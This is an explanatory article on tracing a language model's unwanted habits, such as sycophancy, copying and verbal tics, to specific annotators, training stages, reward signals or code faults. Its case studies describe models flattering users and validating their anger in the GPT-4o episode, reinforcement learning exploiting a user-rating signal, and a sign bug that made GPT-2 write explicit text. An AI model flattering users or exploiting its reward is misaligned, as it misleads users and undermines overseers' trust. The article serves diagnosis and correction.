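# Diagnosing whether a model's unwanted behaviour comes from particular annotators in its preference data

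## How annotators' choices become model behaviour

Developers first pretrain a large language model on a huge body of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example responses, to give the model the manner of an assistant, and preference training to adjust that manner using judgements about which of two responses is better. The people or AI models that supply these judgements are called annotators. In the early work they were usually contractors, but they also include users who click a rating in a chat product and AI models that developers use as judges.

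Preference training can also give a model habits that nobody intended. Lambert's online textbook chapter *Preference Data* lists flattery, wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that preference data can pass on. A few annotators may have rewarded such a habit, or nearly all of them may have rewarded it a little (a shared bias). It may instead have come from the SFT examples or from pretraining. The remedy depends on the source, since discarding one group's judgements helps only if that group caused the habit. Telling these cases apart first requires knowing how training turns annotators' judgements into model behaviour.

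### From a judgement to a preference pair

Suppose a user pastes in a short story and asks for comments. The developer samples two responses, typically from the SFT model. Response A calls the story wonderful and then lists its faults. Response B lists the same faults without the praise. An annotator picks A. The developer stores a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, A marked as chosen and B marked as rejected. A feature is any measurable property of a response that annotators may favour, such as its length. The feature of interest here is flattery.

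The stored pair doesn't record why the annotator made the choice. They may have enjoyed the praise, found A's list of faults clearer, or just clicked the response on the left. The pair also doesn't record how good the responses were. As Lambert points out, "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown, and both responses may be wrong. Many interfaces let annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary signal before training.

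The developer then pools all the annotators' judgements into one dataset, and the training method treats them as noisy readings of a single underlying preference.

### From pooled pairs to a model

The usual description of that underlying preference is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every response a score r, the reward, and sets the probability that annotators choose A over B at

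P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the probability that annotators choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The formula can also be solved for the gap. If annotators choose A at a rate P, the gap must be ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of choosing A.

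A reward model is a model that learns such scores from preference pairs. Developers often build one by taking the SFT model and adding a layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise

loss = −average of ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all the pairs in the file. The loss is near zero when the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wide margin, and it grows when the order is wrong. Where annotators split 54 to 46 over many similar pairs, the loss reaches its minimum at the gap that reproduces 54%. No term in the loss refers to who made the choice.

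In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model next scores fresh responses from the language model, and training shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to the text it trained on, so developers add a penalty for leaving the starting model, which they call the reference. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of responses lies from the reference's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution, which earlier work had also derived. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy π (the policy is the language model in its role as a chooser of responses) is

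π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Training to the optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It therefore multiplies the odds of response A against response B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). A small β means a weak penalty, which lets small gaps in reward produce large differences in probability.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward, which comes out as β ln(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels, because only the gap counts. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss that applies to the language model directly:

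loss = −average of ln sigmoid(β ln[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

So, in theory, any bias in the pooled judgements has the same effect on the model under DPO as under RLHF. The main practical difference for an investigator is that RLHF produces a reward model to examine, while DPO requires recovering the implied reward from two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), one from before preference training and one from after.

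### How a tenth of the annotators can set the behaviour

In this example, the two responses in each pair differ only in flattery. Ninety per cent of the annotators are indifferent to it and choose the flattering response half the time. The other 10% choose it 90% of the time. They are an annotator subset, which can be a single annotator or a group defined by vendor, language, hiring cohort, period or instruction version. Their annotator effect, meaning how much more they favour a feature than others do on comparable pairs, is 40 percentage points. The calculation below assumes β = 0.05 and a starting model that flatters in half of its responses.

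| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate of choosing flattery | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 | 54% |
| Reward gap | ln(0.54 / 0.46) | 0.16 |
| Growth in the odds of flattery | exp(0.16 / 0.05) | about 25-fold |
| Share of flattering outputs at the optimum | 25 / (25 + 1) | about 96% |

Most of the growth comes from β. Rafailov and colleagues tried DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in one experiment. The same gap of 0.16 gives 83% flattering outputs at β = 0.1, 54% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 5. The pooled annotators also chose flattery 54% of the time.

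The change also depends on the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that it scales with the starting probability of the behaviour times the probability of its absence, so training has little to amplify in a model that almost never flatters. If flattery starts at 1% of outputs, the 25-fold growth in odds raises it to about 20%.

The example also depends heavily on the majority being indifferent to flattery. If the ninety per cent mildly dislike it and choose it 45% of the time, the pooled rate drops to 49.5% and flattery falls from 50% of outputs to about 40%. Without the subset, it would have fallen to about 2%. The subset's influence is still very large, but the model now flatters less than it used to, so the developer has little reason to look for a cause.

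A small group of annotators with a consistent bias can affect a reward model even when the dataset is large. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues this for annotators whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions, and the same reasoning applies to any subset. If a fraction f of the judgements shifts by an amount δ, the pooled rate moves by f × δ, regardless of the dataset's size. Random errors cancel as judgements accumulate, but a constant bias remains and becomes easier for the reward model to fit. Over 10,000 pairs, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, well below a shift of four points. In the paper's illustration, a shift of three points yields a reward gap of 0.12, which would multiply the odds by 11 at β = 0.05. The paper assumes these values and has no measurements from real annotators.

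The 96% is a theoretical optimum, and finite training may stop short of it. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and limited capacity and computing power keep the policy from reaching the exact solution. Rewards also vary among flattering responses. Shapira and colleagues show that when the penalty is weak, a few responses with extremely high rewards can dominate the result and even reverse its direction. (Their β is the inverse of the quantity used here.)

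The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The same researchers took factual questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement with the error became more frequent on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average reward, and less frequent on the others. The experiment tested each finished reward model as a whole, so we cannot tell from it which annotators, if any, caused the bias towards agreement.

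### The records that a diagnosis needs

Annotators may choose the flattering response 54% of the time overall because a tenth of them choose it 90% of the time and the rest 50%, or because every annotator chooses it 54% of the time. Both cases produce the same reward gap and the same model at the optimum. In the first case, removing the biased tenth returns the model's flattery to its starting rate, while in the second, removing any tenth does not change how often the model flatters. Telling the cases apart requires a record of which annotator made each choice, in addition to the preference pairs.

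Developers make the loss worse when they collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority label. Imagine ten annotators, three of whom vote on each pair, chosen at random and voting independently:

| What the file keeps | One annotator in ten chooses flattery 90% of the time, the rest 50% | All ten choose flattery 54% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | flattery wins 56.0% of pairs | flattery wins 56.0% of pairs |
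| Vote counts without names | 3–0 for flattery on 15.5% of pairs | 3–0 for flattery on 15.7% of pairs |
| Every vote with an annotator ID | one annotator at 90%, nine at 50% | ten annotators at 54% |

The cases differ only in the last row. With a hundred votes per person, that difference would be easy to detect, because chance moves an individual's rate by about five points and the partisan's rate is 40 points from the others'. Majority voting slightly amplifies the partisan's influence. The majority label favours flattery in 56% of pairs, compared with 54% of single votes, because the partisan decides the label whenever the other two annotators split. At β = 0.05, this increase raises the theoretical optimum from 96% to 99%.

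Aggregation also obscures individual annotators' judgements outside preference data. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared majority labels with the votes of real annotators who had classified texts. In a dataset of emotions, the majority label for disgust agreed poorly (a chance-corrected agreement below 0.3) with 27 of the 82 annotators. They distinguish four levels of release: the aggregate label alone, the distribution of votes, individual votes under anonymous IDs, and individual votes with social and demographic information. They urge dataset developers to publish individual votes, preferably anonymously. Votes with anonymous IDs are enough for the method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which clusters annotators by how often they agree with one another.

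IDs alone will not settle the cause, because annotators differ in what they work on. A confounder is something that goes with both the annotator and the choice, such as the type of prompt that a vendor's team happened to receive. The useful records are therefore the ones that describe the circumstances of each judgement:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Annotator ID, which may be anonymous | comparing one person's choices with everyone else's |
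| Vendor, with language and hiring cohort | finding a tilt that a whole team shares |
| Time of the judgement | dating the start of a tilt, or seeing it grow within a session |
| Instruction version | checking whether a change of guidelines came first |
| Interface, including display order and rating scale | ruling out a habit of picking the left-hand response |
| Source of each response (model, checkpoint, settings) | separating a taste for a feature from a taste for one model's writing |
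| Author of the prompt | seeing whether annotators judged replies to their own questions |
| Individual votes before pooling | everything in the table of votes above |

The record of who wrote each prompt is easy to overlook. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery gets worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, because that person may reward a response for sharing their mistake. They have not tested this, and nobody can test it on a dataset that doesn't record who wrote each prompt.

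Annotators who work for one vendor share training, schedules and conditions, so their judgements may be correlated and provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster, would provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. According to the same paper, an outside analyst can usually obtain the prompts, responses and labels, and often the timestamps, but cannot rely on finding annotator IDs, and the logs of who received which task are often missing. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends that dataset documentation cover the labelling instructions and the annotators' demographics, which would fill some of these gaps with little extra work if developers did it during collection.

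### Who supplies the judgements

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom they hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. If a team of that size split the work equally, the ten per cent in the worked example would be four people.

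InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the reward model trained on every pair within each ranking. One person's ranking therefore added between 6 and 36 pairs to the data, so anyone who counts pairs as independent evidence about an annotator will be far too confident. Training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited annotators who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as the training annotators did. This is evidence against the model being fitted to the quirks of a few contractors, but weaker evidence against a shared bias, because both groups came from the same vendors.

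Developers now buy human judgements on a larger and more commercial scale. In Lambert's account, the buyer and a vendor agree on long written instructions, and the data arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. Buyers use the early weeks for calibration and tend to discard more of the data from them. The batch, date, instructions and model that wrote the responses may all change together, so a diagnosis has to separate their effects afterwards. Developers also collect judgements through their products, using thumbs up and down or showing a user two answers side by side, and visitors to the public site Arena vote between the answers of competing models. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data together with the collection methods, and the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest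 models is not public.

Many of the pipelines that developers do describe use an AI judge instead of a human annotator. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored several candidate responses per prompt, using a 1-to-10 helpfulness scale for most of the data. The highest-scoring candidate became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a judge model scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness.

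When a language model judges outputs, its prompt serves as the annotator's instructions, and small changes to it can alter the results. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries from their DPO model with another model's. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries 47% of the time under a simple prompt, and 54% of the time under a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. Human judges preferred the DPO model's summaries 58% of the time. The prompt therefore belongs in the records as a version of the instructions.

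The rule for which judgements to keep also shapes the preference data. *FinTrace* (2026), a project on financial tasks that require software tools, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare its trained model's attempts with reference attempts. It randomised which attempt appeared first to guard against position bias, then kept only the pairs in which the reference won. Every chosen response in the resulting file therefore comes from the reference set, and every rejected one comes from the trained model. An analysis of that file alone could not separate the judge's preference for a feature from differences between the two sources.

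A single pipeline can also mix human and artificial judgement. NVIDIA's developers trained the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on the human-annotated HelpSteer3 dataset, votes from Arena users and synthetic safety data. This reward model is generative, meaning it writes out a comparison before giving its scores. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a generative reward model compared every pair of responses sampled for a prompt, and the developers added a length adjustment and a bonus for concise answers. If the finished model writes tersely, the annotators, the Arena users, the reward model's own biases and the developers' rules about length are all possible causes.

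Some preference pairs have no annotator in the ordinary sense. *Olmo 3* (2025) built pairs for its reasoning version by generating chosen and rejected responses meant to differ in capability, so the label depends on how each response was generated. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) combined human-annotated datasets with pairs in which a stronger model wrote the bad response and a weaker one wrote the good response. For pairs made this way, the natural subset to examine is those that share a source model or a generation recipe.

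When a single AI judge labels an entire dataset, there are no other annotators to compare it with. Its preferences become a bias shared by the whole dataset, which can be detected only if a second judge or people label the same pairs. The judge may also have influenced the model in other ways. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to Tulu 3, an open family of models based on Llama 3.1, for which GPT-4o both rated newly generated preference pairs and wrote some of the example responses for SFT. A mannerism of GPT-4o in the finished model could have come from either source, and the ratings are responsible only if preference training made it stronger than it was after SFT.

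## Finding the training stage that introduced the behaviour

An investigator can find out whether a mannerism came from SFT, the preference judgements or somewhere else by measuring its rate in every checkpoint and looking for the stage at which the rate changes. This doesn't require annotator IDs or retraining, so it makes sense to do it before examining individual annotators' choices. If the behaviour was just as common before preference training as after it, the current round of judgements did not introduce it.

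### Turning a complaint into a rate

To compare checkpoints, the investigator has to turn complaints that a model flatters users or has become oddly familiar into a number, usually the percentage of responses that show the behaviour on a fixed set of prompts. The behaviour needs a definition that two readers would apply in the same way, such as "praises the user's work before assessing it". The set needs prompts that give the behaviour a chance to occur, plus some ordinary ones to show how far it has spread. Every checkpoint answers the same prompts with the same sampling settings and system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). With 500 prompts and one response to each, a rate of 30% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a two-point rise between checkpoints could easily be chance, but a ten-point rise is very unlikely to be.

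Some behaviours are easy to count. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked how often the model used particular verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

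To measure flattery, a person or a language model has to classify each response. Asking a model judge whether a response flatters the user is safer than asking which of two responses is better, because the judge may itself favour flattering responses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models pairs of responses that differed mainly in how much they agreed with the user. The models picked the more sycophantic response roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

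General measures of quality are a poor substitute for measuring how often the behaviour occurs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions.

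### Comparing the checkpoints

The SFT model and the final model can answer the prompts directly. A base model, which has only been pretrained, tends to continue a text instead of replying to it, so the investigator first shows it a few sample exchanges or compares the probabilities it assigns to two prepared responses. To test the labels, the investigator takes the preference pairs in which only one response has the feature and counts how often annotators chose that response. A reward model doesn't write responses unless it is generative, so the investigator has it score pairs that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature. The last test runs the prompts through the product, because the product adds a system prompt and serving software to the final checkpoint.

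| Pattern | Likely source | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| As common in the base or SFT model as in the final model | pretraining or the SFT examples | search the SFT data, including responses that earlier models wrote |
| Rises in preference training; the labels and the reward model both favour it | the judgements, through a subset or a shared bias | compare the annotators |
| Rises in preference training; the reward model favours it but the labels do not | the model from which the reward model started, or a poor fit to the labels | train a second reward model on the same pairs from a different base |
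| Appears in the final model or the product; neither the labels nor the reward model favours it | another reward signal, the optimisation, a code fault or the serving software | score outputs with every reward signal; run the same weights on other hardware |

More than one row can apply. Suppose a model flatters in 5% of its responses after pretraining, 20% after SFT and 45% after preference training. Preference training added more percentage points (25 against 15), but SFT multiplied the odds of flattery by more (4.8 against 3.3). Odds are arguably the better scale, since the theoretical optimum of preference training multiplies odds, but on either scale the increase at each stage needs an explanation.

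The log-ratios that give the implied reward under DPO can mislead, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found when they compared models on single-word answers. A junk word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a far larger log-ratio than a real answer that rises from 10% to 30%. They therefore weighted each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

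score = ½ (p_before + p_after) × ln(p_after / p_before).

The real answer then scores 0.22, and the junk word scores close to zero. To test this measure, the researchers fine-tuned a small model to favour ten words connected with authority. The measure recovered those words better than the others they tried.

### How values changed across the stages of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 suits a stage-by-stage comparison because its developers released the model from every training stage, along with the data. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 post from the MATS research programme, follows the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version through five checkpoints. The test uses 43,960 queries, each of which sets two values from a list of 265 against each other. A language model judged how strongly each response favoured either value, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these judgements to score every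 value.

The scores changed most during SFT on instruction examples and during DPO, less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning examples, and least during the final reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect this last stage did little because its rewards came only from answers that a program could verify. SFT raised safety-related values such as "trauma responsiveness", which the researchers attribute to explicit safety data in the SFT mix. DPO then reversed part of the increase. Someone who tested only the finished model would see weak safety values and might wrongly blame the SFT data. The result concerns a whole DPO dataset, so it doesn't show how individual annotators affected the scores.

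The result may also reflect refusals more than values. For many of the safety-related values, the test counts a refusal as the most favourable response, so a model that refuses less will score lower on all of them. The researchers built a second version with queries and model answers that avoid refusals. Changes in the values still correlated with refusal, though less strongly.

In a side experiment that complicates the table above, they applied DPO to the Olmo SFT model using HH-Harmless, a set of human judgements about harmful requests. The model became less safe even though the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. The researchers' explanation is that even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written by itself. An investigator who checked only which response the labels favoured would find nothing wrong with the labels and might start looking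 for a bug. With DPO, comparing the chosen responses with the SFT model's own answers to the same prompts, as well as with the rejected responses, is therefore useful.

### When the labels favour the behaviour

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using the choices of Scale AI workers, who picked the best of four summaries. The model learned to copy sentences from the source text. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), about 8% of the sentences in the original model's news summaries came straight from the article, compared with 97.5% after training. For Reddit posts, the figure rose from about 4% to 71%.

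The annotators' choices explain this. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and copying is quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues compared human-written summaries with summaries that copied the source's first three sentences. The majority of three annotators chose the copied text for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better.

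Even without annotator IDs, these figures help to distinguish a bias confined to a subset of annotators from a shared one. If three people vote independently, their majority will choose the copied text 97% of the time only if each chooses it about 90% of the time on average. A tenth of the workforce could not produce that result if the rest were indifferent, so the preference for copied text must have been widespread.

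A related finding from the same project shows why the comparison should include the starting model. The trained model opened its news summaries with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with a dispensable preamble. The starting model had already shown the same avoidance, with rates of 10.4% and 1.0%, so the researchers concluded that they could not credit the reward model with anything beyond rewarding copying. Without the starting model's rates, the avoidance might have looked like a refinement learned from the annotators.

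### When the reward model departs from its labels

A reward model can favour a feature that its labels do not, or favour it more strongly than they do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one response that differ mainly in the feature under test. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that both versions would have the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature.

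Averaged over the features, four open reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. They did worse than coin flips on jargon and vagueness, but conflicted only about 15% of the time on list formatting. On sycophancy, they picked the flattering version about as often as people did overall, yet their choices differed from people's on about 40% of individual pairs, so similar overall rates do not prove that a reward model has learned the same preference.

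The researchers then looked for the features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one response used list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, the features correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The preference for lists fits the second row of the table, since the labels favour lists too. The preference for jargon seems to have been slight in the labels and strengthened by training.

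The people who judged the counterfactual pairs were new recruits, not the annotators who produced the Skywork labels. A conflict between their judgements and the reward model's could therefore mean that the model generalised wrongly from its labels, or that the original annotators had different preferences. When the researchers trained the reward models further on pairs that penalised each feature, the average conflict fell to 32.5%. That doesn't show where the bias came from either, because such pairs can suppress a bias whatever its source.

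*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model with the labels it was trained on. The study used Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, and two versions of an open reward model, from before and after training on that dataset.

| Before training on the dataset | After training on it | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| agreed with the label | agreed | 48% |
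| disagreed | agreed | 26% |
| disagreed | disagreed | 18% |
| agreed | disagreed | 8% |

The trained reward model gave the higher score to the rejected response in 26% of the pairs it had trained on. Much of this disagreement may be harmless. GPT-4 Turbo, which classified every response, gave both responses the same classification for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, so many labels were probably close to arbitrary, and a model fitted to the whole pool should contradict some of them. Where the classifications differed, they matched the human label in 86% of the pairs on which the reward model had agreed with the label throughout, but in only 34% of those on which it had disagreed throughout. Either the labels in the second group were poor, or the two models shared a standard of good behaviour that differed from the annotators'. Revel and colleagues could not test the second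 explanation without the pretraining data.

Their comparison also shows how measuring a reward model before and after it trains on a dataset can rule out a group of annotators as the source of a behaviour. They regressed rewards on features to estimate each feature's effect on the reward. Training on the dataset raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The annotators' judgements therefore reduced the preference for eloquence, which came from pretraining or from the three other preference datasets on which the earlier version had trained. An investigator who saw only the finished model, which still rewards eloquence, might wrongly blame these annotators.

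Christian and colleagues traced one difference between reward models to pretraining. They had ten leading reward models, all built on either Llama or Gemma, score every possible one-word answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The difference appeared even between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, and it was already present in the probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to the words.

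The researchers then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start of training, narrowed early, and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through, before it had closed. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even with that many, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two. Another team's reward models also showed a gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

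These results come from one-word answers about values, so flattery and wordiness may not be inherited to the same degree. The experiment still provides a test. If two reward models start from different base models, train on the same preference pairs, and score a feature differently, the labels alone cannot explain the difference.

### When the fault lies in the code or the serving software

The project that taught GPT-2 to copy also produced a failure for which the annotators bore no responsibility. In a separate task, Ziegler and colleagues were training the model to continue stories in a positive tone when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. In the notation used earlier, the training was now aiming at

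π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(−r(x, y) / β),

which makes a response less likely the better its score. The instructions had told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out when it had finished.

This case belongs in the table's last row because neither the labels nor the reward model would show a preference for explicit text, though someone who saw only the outputs might suspect that some annotators had rewarded it. A quick check is to score samples from the start and end of training with the stored reward model. The average score should rise during training, and if it falls steeply, the optimiser is probably minimising the reward.

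Serving faults arise when a model is run, after training has ended. In February 2024 ChatGPT began to produce nonsense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that an optimisation had introduced a bug into the step that selects each token (a word or piece of a word), because low-level code gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics processors. Running the same weights on other hardware would expose this kind of fault. The start date can also help identify it, since a serving fault can begin on a day when no new model was released.

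The system prompt can also change behaviour without any training, and it is more likely than a hardware fault to produce a consistent style. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, then started the full rollback on Monday. An investigator should therefore test the final checkpoint with and without the product's system prompt.

### When one reward signal among several is responsible

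Developers often combine several reward signals, and the behaviour may come from one that doesn't depend on the contractors' preference pairs. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering responses 0.1 lower than plain ones. At β = 0.05, a model that starts at 50% flattery would drop to about 12% at the optimum. If the developer then gives a fifth of the total weight to user ratings, which score flattery 0.6 higher, the combined gap becomes 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.04, and flattery rises to about 69%. The primary signal still scores flattery 0.1 lower, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

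In a lecture on the episode, Lambert interprets it as the user signal overpowering the primary rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning will always optimise the objective that is easiest to move. Users who click ratings count as annotators, so real annotators probably contributed to the behaviour, but the published evidence does not isolate their effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The rollback reversed everything at once, so nobody could tell from the improvement that followed which change was responsible. OpenAI has not said whether the clicks favoured flattery because of a minority of users or most of them.

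OpenAI's investigation of why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins went further, because it tested the reward signals separately. The habit had looked minor in November 2025. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase, and OpenAI broke down the mentions by the personality setting users had selected. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a response under Nerdy contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response under other settings, since (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

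That concentration did not establish the cause. Nerdy's system prompt included instructions to use playful language and acknowledge the strangeness of the world, which might have been enough to bring out goblins on its own. OpenAI suspected that training played a part because the habit had grown from one release to the next. Using Codex, its coding agent, it gathered outputs from reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing outputs for the same task removes the most obvious confounder, which is that some tasks both invite talk of goblins and earn high rewards.

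The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions over the course of training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

The habit then had a second way to spread, because developers often reuse responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as SFT examples. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, while most uses of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although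 GPT-5.5 never shipped with the Nerdy setting, it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to the Codex prompt.

The source here was a reward signal, not a group of people. The evidence is strong for an industrial case, but OpenAI reports only how often the signal favoured creature words, not by how much, and has not published an otherwise identical run without it. Reusing model outputs as SFT data also makes the first row of the table less reliable. A comparison of GPT-5.5's checkpoints alone could have shown the goblins in the SFT model and led investigators to rule out preference training, even though the SFT examples contained a habit that an earlier model's rewards had reinforced. Human judgements can be passed on in the same way, so a behaviour that predates this round of preference training may still come from the annotators of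 an earlier one.

### Two errors of blame

A team can blame annotators for a behaviour that came from the base model or a bug. The mistake is easy to make because annotators are the most visible source of values in the pipeline, and a search through thousands of judgements will nearly always find some that seem to reward the behaviour. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* makes a similar point about methods that rank training examples by their influence on a behaviour, because some example always ranks first, whether or not it explains the behaviour. In their DPO data for Olmo 3, the researchers found one pair that pushed the model towards validating a user's psychosis and another that pushed against it, and they could not tell from the ranking why the first kind had prevailed. It is reasonable to suspect annotators when the behaviour becomes more frequent during preference training and the labels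 favour it across many pairs. A team that discards annotators' work on weaker evidence loses data and probably won't remove the behaviour.

The opposite error is to rule out the annotators too early, often because the suspect judgements are a small share of the data. A small share is weak evidence that those judgements didn't cause the behaviour, as the earlier worked example showed with a consistent tenth of the annotators. The goblins spread from a setting that accounted for one in forty of ChatGPT's responses, though its share of the training data may have been different.

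Suspecting a code fault can also lead a team to end its inquiry too soon, because bugs are common and quick to fix, and blaming one doesn't require accusing a colleague or a vendor. A bug explains only the behaviour it can produce. Correcting the reversed sign in the GPT-2 project would not have fixed the copied summaries, because the annotators did prefer them. After fixing a bug, the team needs to measure the rate of the unwanted behaviour again on the same prompts.

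Good average scores are no more reassuring. Debiasing the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* left their average on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, essentially unchanged, so that average would not have exposed the biases in the first place. Agreement between annotators has a similar blind spot. Two annotators who choose the flattering response at rates p and q, independently of each other, agree with probability

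pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If q is 50%, the result is 50% for any p. If one of ten annotators picks flattery 90% of the time and the other nine are indifferent, that annotator agrees with each of the nine as often as they agree with each other, so the agreement table would show the same rate for every pair.

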